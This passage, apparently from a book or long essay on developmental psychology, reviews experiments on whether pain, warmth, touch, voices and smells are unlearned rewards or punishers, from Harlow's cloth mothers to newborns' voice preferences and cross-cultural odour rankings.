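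Melzack compared Sandy and Clipper with four normally reared dogs in a small enclosure where one side of the floor gave electric shocks. The normal dogs learned to avoid that side after an average of four or five shocks, but neither Sandy nor Clipper had learned after 50. He then chased each dog with a toy car that gave a shock when it touched the dog. Normal dogs kept away from the car after about two shocks. Clipper squealed at each of the first 12 shocks but stayed where he was. He then began leaping about wildly after each shock, often straight back into the car. From the 31st shock, he dodged the car as well as a normal dog. Sandy sat through 15 shocks without visible emotion and squealed at the next nine. After that, he would run to one corner and sit there tensely with his back to the car.

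Clipper's squeals suggest that the shocks were unpleasant to him long before he responded to them usefully. He didn't know where the pain came from or what would stop it, and he took about 30 shocks to learn this. Pain, like thirst, may feel bad without any learning, even though the sensible response to it has to be learned.

It is harder to explain why the dogs hardly reacted to burns. Melzack and colleagues suggest that dogs fresh from isolation were too excited by everything around them to attend to the painful stimulus. Some evidence from a later experiment supports this. Two beagles were slow to learn whether a black or white card marked the door to food, a task unrelated to pain, and one of them teetered at the edge of its cage for 12 days rather than jump down a foot to the floor. However, in his thesis Melzack had also shocked Sandy and Clipper in their own cages, where nothing was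 new, and they still reacted less than normal dogs. He also suggested that normal dogs have learned to fear pain, and that this fear makes the pain worse.

So experience probably affects how bad pain is, as well as what animals do about it. But as with any deprivation experiment, failure after months alone in a box doesn't prove that normal dogs learn to dislike burns. All ten terriers reacted violently to strong shocks, so isolation had not made them indifferent to pain in general.

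### Rat pups that approach the smell of a shock

Regina Sullivan and colleagues have shown that if a very young rat gets a shock while smelling something new, it later approaches the smell. *Developmental transitions in amygdala PKC isoforms and AMPA receptor expression* describes a version in which pups smell peppermint eight times for 30 seconds, with a mild shock to the tail in the last second each time. Pups up to about nine days old learn to like the smell, while older pups learn to avoid it.

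This may be useful to a pup, which can't survive without its mother. It recognises her by smell, and she sometimes steps on it. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* gives this as a reason for pain to make a pup approach. A pup that learned to avoid the smell of whoever hurt it might starve. At around ten days, pups begin to walk, leave the nest and encounter things they need to avoid.

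The experiment doesn't show whether the shock is a reward, a punisher or neither for a young pup, because the shock comes whatever the pup does. The pup could dislike the shock and still come to like the smell. An experimenter could test the shock's effect by seeing whether pups learn a movement that produces it or one that prevents it.

Evidence from the brain suggests that the change at ten days is not itself learned. According to *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment*, pain signals reach the amygdala in younger pups but cause no learning there because the pups have very little corticosterone, a stress hormone. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* reports that a drug that suppresses the amygdala during training prevents older pups from learning to avoid the smell.

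For some days after the change, a pup can learn either to like or to avoid a smell paired with shocks. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* describes an experiment by Moriceau and Sullivan in which pups of this age learned to avoid the smell if their mother was absent during the shocks, but to like it if she was there. Her presence lowered their corticosterone. When the experimenters restored the hormone, even just in the amygdala, the pups learned to avoid the smell with their mother beside them. Since a dose of hormone can't teach a pup what a shock leads to, it must have affected whether the pup attached the badness of the shock to the smell.

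A study of human children by Nim Tottenham and colleagues (2019) fits this reading. Preschool children saw a shape paired with an unpleasant noise, either with a parent present or without one. Those who had learned alone later avoided the shape, but those who had learned with a parent present tended to approach it, especially if they had low levels of cortisol, the human counterpart of corticosterone. *Does Parental Presence Influence Child Performance on an Emotional Go/No‐Go Task* notes that a parent's presence is often enough to reduce children's cortisol in stressful situations. The children said they disliked the noise, so for those who had learned with a parent present, the shape became attractive even though the noise stayed unpleasant. However, the study used a noise rather than pain, and preschoolers are much older in development than nine-day-old rats.

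The findings in pups are therefore evidence against the idea that pain always makes whatever goes with it bad, but they are little evidence against the idea that pain itself is bad without learning. Goksan and colleagues point out that these findings might also explain why the babies they studied showed no clear amygdala response.

### Accepting pain for something else

Adults also approach things that hurt, such as marathons, chillies and injections. In Ivan Pavlov's laboratory, dogs that regularly got food after an electric shock stopped struggling at the shock and began to salivate.

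Melzack's experiment with 104 rats may explain such cases. A rat had to choose between a lit door, which opened onto food, and a dark one, which was locked. Some rats got a shock for touching the dark door and others for touching the lit one. Rats shocked at the lit door learned that it led to food and eventually went through it despite the shock, but first they would approach it and back away many times, give the dark door a quick push, and then return. The slowest group took over eight hours on average to complete their trials, whereas similar rats that got no shocks took about 12 minutes.

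These rats still disliked the shock but wanted the food more. The same is true of someone who winces at an injection but holds out an arm anyway, and neither case is evidence against pain's innate badness. Pavlov's dogs are a harder case because they no longer seemed to mind the shock. Perhaps it had gained so much value as a signal for food that its badness no longer showed, or perhaps expecting food made it hurt less. Melzack notes that intense excitement in war or sport can block pain entirely, even in people with severe wounds, so there is no pain to outweigh. People who come to enjoy the burn of chilli may have had a more lasting change in how they value it. But an unlearned response can still change with experience, as when babies come to accept bitter formula.

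### Does pain punish without prior learning?

Newborns almost certainly detect painful stimuli and respond to them. There is also good evidence from rats that pain punishes arbitrary actions. Rats that received a shock at the dark door made fewer than nine errors on average, while rats that received no shocks made more than 20. The action was arbitrary because neither darkness nor pushing one door rather than another is naturally connected with pain.

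This was equally true of rats that had lived alone in narrow cages since they were 18 days old and had never been shocked. They made about as few errors as isolated rats that had already been shocked in their cages, so they did not need practice with shocks to learn from them. They had spent their first weeks with their littermates, however, and had surely been bitten or scratched occasionally. It is doubtful that this taught them to find pain bad. If pain were a secondary punisher, it would have to get its badness from something worse that regularly follows it, and most knocks and scratches in early life have little consequence. Evidence from children without Nav1.7 also suggests that bodily damage is a weak candidate for that worse outcome.

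Pain is therefore very probably a primary punisher, at least in animals past infancy. Whether pain can punish an action in a newborn human is less certain, because the evidence consists of brain scans, reflexes and facial expressions, and a direct experiment would be unethical. The missing evidence from animals would be easier to get. Researchers could rear mice without working Nav1.7, switch the channel on in adulthood, and test whether the first pain the mice ever feel stops them from pressing a lever.

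## Warmth and gentle touch

Burning heat is a punisher whatever the body's state. Milder heat can be a reward or a punisher, depending on whether the body is too cold or too hot. The physiologist Michel Cabanac showed this with people sitting in baths. When the bath had chilled them, they enjoyed dipping a hand into hot water and disliked cold water, but when it had overheated them, they preferred the cold water. Cabanac called this kind of change alliesthesia, and *Sensory pleasure* describes temperature as a case where it is easy to observe. His results fit the entry for temperature in Rolls's table.

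### Working for heat

Reports that warm water feels pleasant do not show that people will work for it. Weiss and Laties (1961) found that rats kept in the cold learned to press a lever that briefly switched on an infrared lamp. The rats pressed less often when each press produced more heat, which makes sense if they were pressing to stay warm enough, because they would need fewer presses with a stronger lamp.

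Most of the rats crouched and shivered for the first several hours and did not press the lever. Weiss and Laties suggested that shivering is a rat's innate way of dealing with cold, and that pressing takes over only when shivering no longer stops the skin from cooling. The rats may also have needed time to learn what the lever did, although one started pressing almost immediately. Either way, an experimenter who watched only the first hour would have seen a reflex and might have concluded that heat was not a goal.

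Cooling can be a reward too. Pigeons in a hot chamber will peck a key for bursts of cool air, and they peck faster the hotter the chamber is.

Lever pressing for warmth is better evidence of reinforcement than huddling, which may be a fixed response. In *Thermoregulatory Behavior in Infant Norway Rats (Rattus norvegicus) and Syrian Golden Hamsters*, Sokoloff, Blumberg and colleagues cooled the surface under 2- and 8-day-old pups and measured how long they took to escape to a warm area. A pup could escape by following an inherited rule to move when cold and stop when warm, but no such rule connects cold with pressing a lever.

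Huddling gives a rat pup touch and familiar smells as well as warmth, so it is hard to know which of them the pup is after. Contact with littermates quiets a pup's ultrasonic cries. Blumberg, Efimova and Alberts found in *Ultrasonic vocalizations by rat pups* that warmth was an important part of this effect, so some of the apparent comfort of company may be relief from cold.

In *Sex difference in thermotactile induction of filial huddling preferences in rats*, Kojima and Alberts describe how rat pups come to prefer huddling with something that smells of their mother. If an experimenter regularly pairs a different odour with warm touch alone, the pups come to prefer that odour instead. Warm touch therefore seems to be a reward that gives the odour its value. But very young pups also come to like an odour paired with electric shocks, so the fact that a pup has learned to like an odour is weak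 evidence that whatever came with it was rewarding.

### Is the value of warmth learned?

Knockouts have shown how mice detect temperature. Mice rely on an ion channel called TRPM8 to detect cold. Those that lack it no longer choose a warm floor over a moderately cool one, though they still avoid a very cold one. Another channel, TRPM2, helps mice detect warmth. Given a choice between floors at 33°C and 38°C, normal mice choose the cooler one, but mice without TRPM2 show no preference. Like the taste receptor results, these findings concern only detection.

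An overheated animal will work for cool air instead of warmth, and this reversal is hard to explain unless at least some of the value of temperature is unlearned. A deprivation experiment would be difficult, because no mammal can grow up without warmth. A pup could learn to like warmth as a signal for food, since warmth comes with milk in the nest, but if that were the only reason, warmth should still attract the animal when it is overheated, and it would have no reason to work for cool air. The animal could also have learned that cool air brings relief when it is hot, but then being too hot would be the unlearned punisher.

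For warmth, the answers to the first three of the four questions are clearly yes, at least in rats, which detect cold, shiver and press a lever for heat. The answer to the fourth is probably yes. It is less certain whether an inexperienced animal knows to look for heat. Some rats have to learn to drink when dehydrated, and a rat may similarly have to feel heat while it is cold before it knows to look for it.

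### Cloth mothers and wire mothers

In keeping with drive theories such as Hull's, most psychologists in the 1950s thought that infants love their mothers because mothers relieve their hunger, thirst and pain, and so become secondary reinforcers. In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) doubted this because people still love their mothers after they stop depending on them for food, when a secondary reinforcer would usually have lost its power.

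Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin who had been rearing rhesus monkeys by bottle, noticed that the infants clung to the gauze nappies on their cage floors and had tantrums when someone removed the nappies for washing. To compare this contact with feeding, he built two heated artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered with sponge rubber and terry cloth. The other was wire mesh, which gave an infant enough support to hold on and feed.

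Eight newborn monkeys lived in cages with access to both a cloth and a wire surrogate mother. Four could get milk only from the cloth mother, and the other four only from the wire one. For 165 days, a device recorded how long they spent on each mother. Both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother, and Harlow's comparison with a later group implies that they spent roughly 18 hours a day on it.

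The most telling result is that the monkeys fed by the wire mother spent less time with her and more with the cloth mother as they got older. If affection came from feeding, every meal should have made the wire mother more attractive. When frightened, the monkeys also went to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) describes a test of this using a mechanical teddy bear that marched towards them beating a drum.

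Infant monkeys cling by reflex, so hours of clinging do not prove that the cloth was a goal. Two other tests by Harlow gave better evidence. In one, a monkey in a box could open a door to look at something outside. The first four monkeys opened it about as often to see the cloth mother as to see another infant monkey, but no more often for the wire mother than for an empty box. It made no difference which mother had given milk. Monkeys that had grown up without either mother opened the door equally often for the cloth mother and the wire mother. The sight of the cloth mother must therefore be a secondary reinforcer that gained its value while the monkeys lived with her, through some reinforcer other than milk.

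In the other test, monkeys had to undo a puzzle with three fastenings to get through a door. Before each trial, they went through the unlocked door and found either the cloth mother or an empty compartment. While they still lived with her, they worked equally hard whether she was there or the compartment was empty. After Harlow separated them from her, they worked much harder when she was behind the door. Undoing fastenings has no natural connection with clinging, so she was clearly a reward by then, at least for monkeys that could not otherwise reach her.

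### What made the cloth mother attractive?

Harlow's experiment is strong evidence against the theory that affection comes from feeding. It is weaker evidence that soft touch is an unlearned reward, because the cloth mother differed from the wire one in several ways.

Warmth is the hardest of these to rule out. Harlow heated both mothers, but the sponge and cloth of one presumably kept a clinging infant warmer than the open mesh of the other. For the first 14 days, the cage floor was also a heating pad wrapped in a gauze nappy. The infants could have learned from it to associate soft cloth with warmth, which would make softness a secondary reinforcer that got its value from heat rather than milk.

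The cloth mother was probably also easier to hold. Harlow's monkeys responded differently to it than to a sloping board covered in the same cloth, so he concluded that clinging matters as well as contact. He thought that support, rocking, sounds and the mother's face might matter too. Some of the preference for cloth may have been a dislike of wire.

Softness alone was not enough to comfort a frightened monkey. Harlow put four of the monkeys in a six-foot cube full of unfamiliar objects. When the cloth mother was there, they rushed to her and clutched her, and after a few sessions they began to explore, returning to her in between. Without her, many of them crouched, rocked and screamed, and their distress scores were twice as high. They often clutched a cloth nappy that was always in the room, but it never calmed them. By this age they seem to have wanted this particular mother, so her value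 included attachment as well as the feel of cloth.

Harlow also gave both mothers to four monkeys that had lived without either until they were 250 days old. These monkeys ate solid food, and neither mother gave milk. For the first 12 to 48 hours they screamed and kept as far away as they could, but within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. The sight of the cloth mother evidently did not attract them until they had touched her, as we would expect if touch is the primary reinforcer and sight the secondary one.

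Harlow and Suomi (1970), in *Nature of love*, varied temperature as well as milk, faces, body surface and motion. According to textbook accounts, infant monkeys preferred a warm wire mother to a cool cloth one for about the first two weeks of life, and then the preference reversed. Very young monkeys are poor at keeping themselves warm, so here too the value of heat depends on the state of the body. The early preference also means that contact was not always the stronger reward, although the 1958 experiment might suggest that it was. The later preference for cool cloth over real warmth would be odd if softness were only a signal for warmth, which is some reason to think that contact has a value of its own.

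### Nerve fibres that respond to stroking

Harlow could not say which sensations from the skin were rewarding. Physiologists have since found nerve fibres in humans that respond especially well to a caress. Marshall, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Spinal signalling of C-fiber mediated pleasant touch in humans*, describe these C-tactile fibres, which end in hairy skin, such as that on the forearm, and lack myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals. Their signals travel at only about a metre a second, and the fibres tire when the same touch is repeated, so they are of little use for identifying what is touching the skin. They fire most when something strokes the skin gently at about 3 centimetres a second.

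In 2009 Line Löken and colleagues recorded from single C-tactile fibres in people's arms while brushing the skin at different speeds. The fibres fired less when the brush moved much slower or faster than 3 centimetres a second, and people rated those speeds as less pleasant. *Touch Satiety* notes that the firing of myelinated touch fibres does not match pleasantness in this way. Liljencrantz and Olausson (2014) use such evidence in *Tactile C fibers and their contributions to pleasant sensations* to propose that C-tactile fibres contribute to the pleasure of skin contact between people.

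The pleasure of gentle stroking fades slowly. Volunteers in *Touch Satiety* felt the same stroke up to 40 times, and at 3 centimetres a second they came to like and want it only slightly less. Food loses its value much faster as someone eats. Stroking therefore does not seem to meet a need that a few minutes can satisfy, unlike heat for a cold rat.

The preference for slow stroking appears early. *Gentle touch perception* reports that children aged 5 to 8 and children aged 9 to 12 both preferred stroking at 3 centimetres a second to stroking ten times slower or faster. Fairhurst and colleagues (2014) found that 9-month-olds' hearts slowed more when someone stroked their arms at about this speed than at slower or faster speeds. Tuulari and colleagues scanned babies a few weeks old and found that gentle stroking activated the insula, a region that responds to such touch in adults.

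A slower heartbeat and an active insula are responses to stroking, but they don't show that it is reinforcing, and these babies had already had opportunities to learn. When adults in *Caressed by music* did the stroking themselves, they averaged 7.8 centimetres a second, within the range that C-tactile fibres respond to best. If parents stroke their babies at similar speeds, a baby will mostly feel such strokes from someone who also feeds and warms it, so it could learn to associate them with food and warmth.

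### Do the fibres explain the pleasure?

The upside-down U describes groups better than individuals. Ilona Croy and colleagues (2021) found it in averaged ratings but not in the ratings of many individual participants. In *Caressed by music*, the favourite speeds of the 48 participants varied considerably. *Hold me or stroke me?* reports that the curve was steeper for people with more positive attitudes to touch and better experiences of it. Good experiences may strengthen the preference, or people who enjoy touch more may seek it out and remember it more fondly. These findings don't rule out an unlearned preference, but an average cannot show that everyone has one.

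The palm presents a similar problem, since it has few C-tactile fibres, if any. *Touch perceptions across skin sites* found that people still preferred medium speeds there, although fast stroking lost less of its appeal than on hairy skin. So people can have roughly the usual preference even where these fibres are very unlikely to produce it directly.

Marshall and colleagues found surprising evidence against a simple link. Researchers had expected C-tactile signals to travel up the spinal cord in the spinothalamic tract, along with signals for pain, temperature and itch. Surgeons sometimes destroy part of this tract on one side to relieve severe cancer pain, and the team tested the forearms of 19 patients before and after the operation. Afterwards most patients could not feel heat or cold on the affected arm, and plant hairs that normally cause itching no longer did so. But stroking felt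 as pleasant as before, though less intense, and the patients still preferred a speed of 3 centimetres a second. Sandpaper felt less rough and less unpleasant.

The signals for pleasant touch may take another route to the brain. Marshall and colleagues also raise the possibility that the patients had learned over a lifetime which speeds go with pleasure, and were now judging the speed from their myelinated fibres. In that case, the feeling from the myelinated fibres would be a secondary reinforcer, like the sight of a fruit. This would explain why people born without working C-fibres don't show the usual curve, since they never had the pleasure from which to learn it. It would also make the patients' ratings poor evidence about how touch is rewarding in the first place.

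*Aβ-CT Affective Touch* (Case, Madian and colleagues, 2023) reports that the pleasantness of both gentle stroking and deep pressure depends on the myelinated fibres. *C-tactile afferent stimulating touch carries a positive affective value* (Pawling, Cannon and colleagues, 2017) notes that people who have lost these fibres but kept their C-fibres describe stroking as feeling rather vague. A weak sensation could still be a reward, but ratings are a bad way to find out. A better test is whether an animal will do something to get the signal.

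### Switching on touch neurons in mice

Sophia Vrontou and colleagues (2013) identified a group of skin neurons in mice that responded to stroking but not to poking or pinching. Caltech's *Sorting Out Stroking Sensations* describes how they tested whether activating these neurons with a drug rather than by stroking was rewarding. In one room of a box, each mouse received the drug, which activated only these neurons. In another room, it received an injection of salt water. When the mice could later choose between the rooms, they clearly preferred the one where they had received the drug.

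Leah Elias and colleagues (2023) studied neurons of the same family, Mrgprb4 neurons, in mice engineered so that blue light on the skin made these neurons fire. *Origins of Pleasurable Touch Traced from Skin to Brain in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that the mice lowered their backs when the light shone on them, as females do when ready to mate. The posture alone could be a reflex, but the mice also returned to the place where the light had shone, and the stimulation activated the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Females without these neurons were much less receptive to males.

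*The impact of C-tactile low-threshold mechanoreceptors on affective touch and social interactions* (Huzard, Martin and colleagues, 2022) studied a different group of mouse neurons, with properties similar to those of human C-tactile fibres. For three days, 12 mice received a drug that activated these neurons while the mice were in the compartment they had liked less. They then spent 32% more time there than before, while 11 control mice, which received the same drug but lacked the receptor for it, showed no change. On a floor that ranged from 5°C to 50°C, activating the neurons did not change which temperature the mice preferred, but they settled sooner at 30°C and stayed there longer. Skin is at about 30°C during a caress, so warmth and touch may add to each other's value.

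Huzard and colleagues also impaired the neurons in other mice. These mice spent more time alone than normal mice did, and 9% less time in contact with their cage mates. They started fewer contacts but received as many, which suggests that they had less reason to seek touch rather than that they disliked it. But the impairment may have been present since birth, so it could have affected their social development.

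Gentle touch can stop being rewarding in some conditions of the nervous system, even when the same neurons fire. In *Neuropathic Pain Driven Loss in the Appetitive Value of Affective Touch*, Zain, Bennett and colleagues found that mice preferred places where light activated their Mrgprb4 neurons, but lost this preference after a nerve injury. Acute pain from an injection of capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, did not remove the preference. Liljencrantz and Olausson describe people with nerve pain who find light touch unpleasant.

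Most of these experiments test reward better than ratings do. In Vrontou's and Huzard's experiments, as in the two-chamber test of the taste cortex, the stimulation was off when the mice chose a compartment. Walking to a compartment is a fairly arbitrary action, although pressing a lever to switch on the neurons would be a stricter test.

### Is the value of touch learned?

Newborns respond to gentle touch, and the evidence that it reinforces arbitrary actions is good in mice and reasonable in monkeys, though the cloth mother's reward to the monkeys included more than touch. Touch does worse than warmth on the fourth question, because the mice in these experiments had lived in nests where their mothers licked and fed them. Since birth, their touch neurons had been active when they received warmth and milk. *Peripheral Neuronal Encoding Of Pleasurable Social Touch*, Elias's dissertation, reports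 that activating these neurons was rewarding even in mice living in isolation. The mice therefore did not need another animal present, but they may have learned earlier to associate touch with what followed it.

Touch is unlikely to get its value from being paired with milk, because Harlow's monkeys became less interested in the wire mother that fed them. Warmth is a more plausible source. The late preference for a cool cloth mother counts against it, but the monkeys that showed it had already spent weeks with cloth and warmth together. Touch is therefore probably a primary reinforcer, but the evidence would be much stronger if touch were shown to reward an animal that had never experienced it together with warmth.

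## Smells and voices, and learning before birth

Every mammal grows up with warmth and touch, so it is hard to tell whether it has learned to value them. Experimenters can test a baby's response to sounds and smells within hours of birth, but even testing that early doesn't rule out learning, because a foetus already hears and smells things in the last months of pregnancy. Some of what newborns like depends on what they heard and smelled in the womb.

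### Choosing a voice

In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave newborns control over whose voice they heard. This is one of the few experiments in which human newborns had to do something fairly arbitrary for a reward. Babies suck on a dummy in bursts, and the researchers made the voice depend on how long the baby paused between bursts. Spence and Freeman (1996), in *Newborn Infants Prefer the Maternal Low-Pass Filtered Voice*, describe their own version of the procedure:

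1. The baby lies in a cot wearing headphones and sucks on a dummy connected to a pressure sensor. The headphones are silent at first, while a computer finds the baby's median pause.
2. After that, each burst of sucking switches on a recording. A burst that follows a shorter pause than the median brings one woman's voice, and a burst that follows a longer pause brings another's. The voice stops when the baby has not sucked for two seconds.
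3. For half the babies, short pauses bring the mother and long pauses bring a stranger. For the other half, the rule is the opposite.

If one group of babies pauses for less time when shorter pauses produce their mother's voice, and another pauses for more time when longer pauses do, the voice is acting as a reward. A voice that only excited or calmed babies could also change their pauses, but it could not shift the two groups in opposite directions.

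Eight of DeCasper and Fifer's ten newborns shifted their pauses in the direction that produced their mother's voice. According to Artful Parent's *Newborns who calm at their mother’s voice*, they had lived in a group nursery and spent at most 12 hours with their mothers.

Spence and Freeman filtered the recordings to remove most sound above 500 hertz, leaving the melody and rhythm of speech but not the words, which is roughly what reaches the womb. Sixteen babies, on average 31 hours old, produced about 30 pauses that brought their mother's voice and 22 that brought the stranger's. The preference was modest: about 57% of pauses brought the mother's voice, where 50% would mean no preference. The researchers tried 62 babies to get 16 complete sessions, because the others fell asleep, cried, would not wake up properly or did not suck in the usual pattern.

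### A story from before birth

Twelve hours might be long enough to learn a voice, so these results alone do not show that the babies learned it in the womb. *Effects of experience on fetal voice recognition* (2003) reports more direct evidence from 60 foetuses at term. Their hearts sped up when a loudspeaker above the abdomen played their mother's voice, and slowed down when it played a stranger's.

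Newborns do not seem to prefer their fathers' voices. Spence (1984), in *Newborns' Preference for Female Voices as a Function of Spectral Composition*, describes babies who had spent as much time with their fathers since birth as the babies in earlier studies had spent with their mothers. They could tell their father's voice from another man's but did not choose it. However, newborns seem to find male voices less rewarding in general, which might also explain this result.

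The best evidence comes from a 1986 experiment by DeCasper and Spence. Women read a particular story aloud twice a day during the last weeks of pregnancy. According to Spence's earlier account, they had read it 68 times on average by the birth. Within three days of birth, the babies could choose to hear this story or a new one by changing how they sucked. They chose the old story more often, even when another baby's mother was reading it. Babies who had heard neither story before birth had no preference, so the old story was not simply more appealing.

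Newborns also choose their mother's language over a foreign one. Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl (2015), in *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen*, report that babies of bilingual mothers respond equally to both of the mother's languages.

These rewards are hard to classify as primary or learned. Babies seem to like a story they heard in the womb merely because they heard it often, since nothing obviously good followed it. Yet nobody would propose that genes specify a liking for one particular story. The unlearned part is more likely to be a general liking for familiar sounds, which makes each baby value whatever it has heard most. A baby with this liking would come to prefer its mother's voice without any gene specifying mothers or voices.

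### Which voices are rewarding?

Newborns will also suck to hear women speaking or singing, and even to hear a heartbeat recorded inside the womb. In Spence and Freeman's study, however, they did not consistently choose their mother's whisper over a stranger's. A whisper keeps the words and rhythm of speech but lacks the low, pitched part of a voice, which a foetus hears best. Babies who needed long pauses to hear their mother heard her 61% of the time, and those who needed short pauses heard her only 45% of the time, because both groups had started pausing for longer.

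In further tests, newborns could tell two whisperers apart but did not find whispers more rewarding than silence. So not every human voice is rewarding at birth. Either voices get their value from what babies heard in the womb, or babies have an unlearned liking for sounds with pitch. These explanations would be hard to separate because almost every hearing baby has heard its mother before birth.

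Recognising a voice is not enough to make it rewarding. Moon and colleagues let 36 newborns suck to hear a single word, "baby", spoken by their mother or by a stranger. Earlier recordings of brain activity had shown that newborns can tell the two apart. The babies sucked about 29 times a minute for their mother's voice and 27 times for the stranger's, which is not a reliable difference. Perhaps one repeated word is too dull to be rewarding, whoever says it.

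Sucking rate is a poor measure of reward unless babies are given a choice, as they were in DeCasper's work. In one of Spence and Freeman's tests, babies sucked faster when sucking first produced a whisper, although whispers were not rewarding in the longer task. The researchers attributed the faster sucking to arousal. In *Learning language before birth*, Ornes describes Swedish newborns who were more likely to keep sucking when they heard American vowels than Swedish ones. Ornes interprets this as the babies stopping to listen to the familiar vowels. *Newborns’ attention to socio-emotional prosodic cues from voices* reports that an artificial voice reduced sucking more than a natural one did, and suggests that this was because the artificial voice was newer to the babies and took more effort to process. A pause in sucking could therefore mean either that a sound is familiar or that it is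 new.

Memories formed in the womb can last for weeks. In *A Melodic Contour Repeatedly Experienced by Human Near-Term Fetuses*, Granier-Deferre, Bassereau and colleagues (2011) had a falling piano melody played to 25 foetuses twice a day for three weeks. Six weeks later, among the sleeping babies whose hearts slowed at the music, the slowing was about twice as large for those hearing the familiar melody. A slower heartbeat is a sign of attention and does not show that the babies still liked the melody. *The Psychologist* reports that newborns' preferences for music they heard before birth disappear by three weeks if they do not hear it again.

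### Anise, carrot and kale

Flavours from a pregnant woman's food can reach the fluid her baby swallows. FoodNavigator's *Maternal diet influences baby tastes* (2001) describes an experiment by Benoist Schaal and colleagues with 24 newborns, half of whose mothers had eaten anise during pregnancy. Just after birth and again four days later, the babies whose mothers had eaten anise turned towards its smell, while the others ignored it or turned away. If we had tested only the first group, we might have concluded that humans innately like anise.

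In a longer study, Julie Mennella and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned women to drink carrot juice in the last three months of pregnancy, carrot juice while breastfeeding, or water at both times. When the babies were about six months old and eating cereal, those exposed to carrot in the womb or through breast milk made fewer negative faces at carrot-flavoured cereal than at plain cereal. In the babies exposed only before birth, some effect had therefore lasted for months.

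Ustun, Reissland and colleagues (2022) also studied foetuses' facial expressions in *Flavor Sensing in Utero and Emerging Discriminative Behaviors in the Human Fetus*. They gave pregnant women a capsule of powdered carrot or kale about 20 minutes before an ultrasound scan. At 32 weeks of pregnancy, foetuses in the kale group made a "cry-face" about 0.7 times a minute, compared with about 0.2 times in the carrot group and in a group whose mothers took no capsule. Foetuses in the carrot group made a "laughter-face" most often, about 0.5 times a minute. The people who coded the faces did not know which group they were watching.

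Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that these names imply more than the experiment can show. A raised corner of the lip was enough to count as a laughter-face, and nobody knows whether the foetus feels anything pleasant. The researchers did not measure whether the flavours had reached the fluid in the womb, and the scans for the group without capsules came from an archive. The results suggest that foetuses can tell the two flavours apart, but are weak evidence that either flavour is a reward or a punisher.

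*Flavor learning and memory in utero*, a follow-up of 32 of these babies by Ustun-Elayan, Blissett and colleagues, is more relevant to learning. The mothers took about 14 more capsules over the three weeks after the last scan. At around three weeks old, the babies smelled kale, carrot and plain water on cotton swabs. They made fewer cry-faces and more laughter-faces at the smell they had been exposed to before birth, even if it was kale. As with the story, familiarity alone may explain this. In principle, a foetus could also learn that a flavour comes before a rise in blood sugar, since both follow its mother's meals, but a capsule with less than half a gram of vegetable powder can't have provided much sugar.

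Fetal rats can learn to associate a smell with its consequences. In *(As yet) unsolved questions about amniotic fluid-borne flavours*, a reply to a critic, Ustun's team point out that researchers can put flavours directly into the womb in rats and sheep. In experiments published in 1982, William Smotherman and colleagues exposed rat fetuses to apple juice and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After birth, the pups avoided the smell of apple, so it was already a secondary punisher when they were born.

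### Smells that animals need not learn

Some smells seem to have an effect without any learning. A mother rabbit visits her nest about once a day and feeds her pups for only a few minutes, so a pup that is slow to find a nipple may starve. Schaal and colleagues (2003) identified a compound in rabbit milk, now called the mammary pheromone, that makes pups search with their heads and grasp with their mouths. Newborn pups respond this way even to a glass rod carrying the compound, and even if they have never fed. Schaal and colleagues argued that learning in the womb could not explain the response either.

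The rabbit pups' searching and grasping could be a reflex, like a baby's sucking. Gérard Coureaud and colleagues (2006) came closer to testing reward by presenting the pheromone once together with a new odour. The next day, the pups searched and grasped in response to the new odour alone. The pheromone had apparently trained them to respond to the new odour, as a primary reinforcer would. But very young rats also come to like odours paired with electric shocks, and the rabbit pups did not have to do anything to get the pheromone. A better test would be whether they learn an unrelated movement to get it.

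The best evidence that some smells are innate punishers comes from laboratory mice, which avoid the smell of predators they have never met and so have had no obvious opportunity to learn what it leads to. Adam Dewan and colleagues (2013) disabled a small family of smell receptors in mice, and the animals no longer avoided predator urine or low concentrations of certain amines. Disabling just one gene from this family, *Taar4*, removed the aversion to the urine. This is surprising because urine contains many compounds. But a mouse without the receptor may simply fail to notice the part of the smell that matters, so this result mainly concerns detection.

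Ko Kobayakawa and colleagues (2007) separated detection from aversion in mice. They used a toxin gene to kill the smell neurons in the upper zone of the lining of the nose. The mice no longer avoided the smells of spoiled food or a fox, but they could still detect them and learned to avoid them after conditioning. The same smell can therefore be a primary punisher through one set of neurons and a secondary punisher through another. This fits Rolls's idea of dedicated pathways rather well.

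The case for an unlearned response is stronger for the smell of a fox than for the smell of spoiled food, because a laboratory mouse might have smelled food spoiling in its cage. Avoiding a smell or freezing at it could still be an inherited response rather than the pursuit of a goal. Kobayakawa's mice show that detecting the smell is not enough to cause the response, but they do not show that a normal mouse would press a lever to make the smell of a fox go away.

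### Do people everywhere like the same smells?

Rolls's table lists the smell of putrefaction as a punisher for humans. Researchers can look for evidence that such responses are innate by comparing cultures. Artin Arshamian and colleagues (2022) asked 225 people from nine non-Western cultures, including hunter-gatherers and city dwellers, to rank ten single-molecule odours from most to least pleasant. Vanillin, the main smell of vanilla, ranked as the most pleasant overall, and isovaleric acid, which smells of sweaty feet, ranked as the least.

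The researchers then worked out how much of the variance in the rankings went with each factor:

| Factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which molecule it was | 41% |
| Differences between individuals | 54% |
| Culture | 6% |

Culture mattered less than most people would probably have expected. Two people from the same society agreed only slightly more about which smells they liked than two people from different societies. If societies taught their members which smells to like, the difference should have been much larger. The chemical properties of the molecules also helped to predict the rankings.

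Still, the 41% doesn't measure how innate these preferences are. Sweat and rotting food smell much the same everywhere and have much the same consequences, so people in every culture could learn to dislike them. The 54% doesn't measure learning either, because people inherit different smell receptors, and some of the variation may be noise from people ranking ten odours once. The rankings also measure which smells people find pleasant, not which ones they will work for. The study makes it likely that humans share some unlearned preferences among smells, but we can't tell from it which ones.

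### The way adults talk to babies

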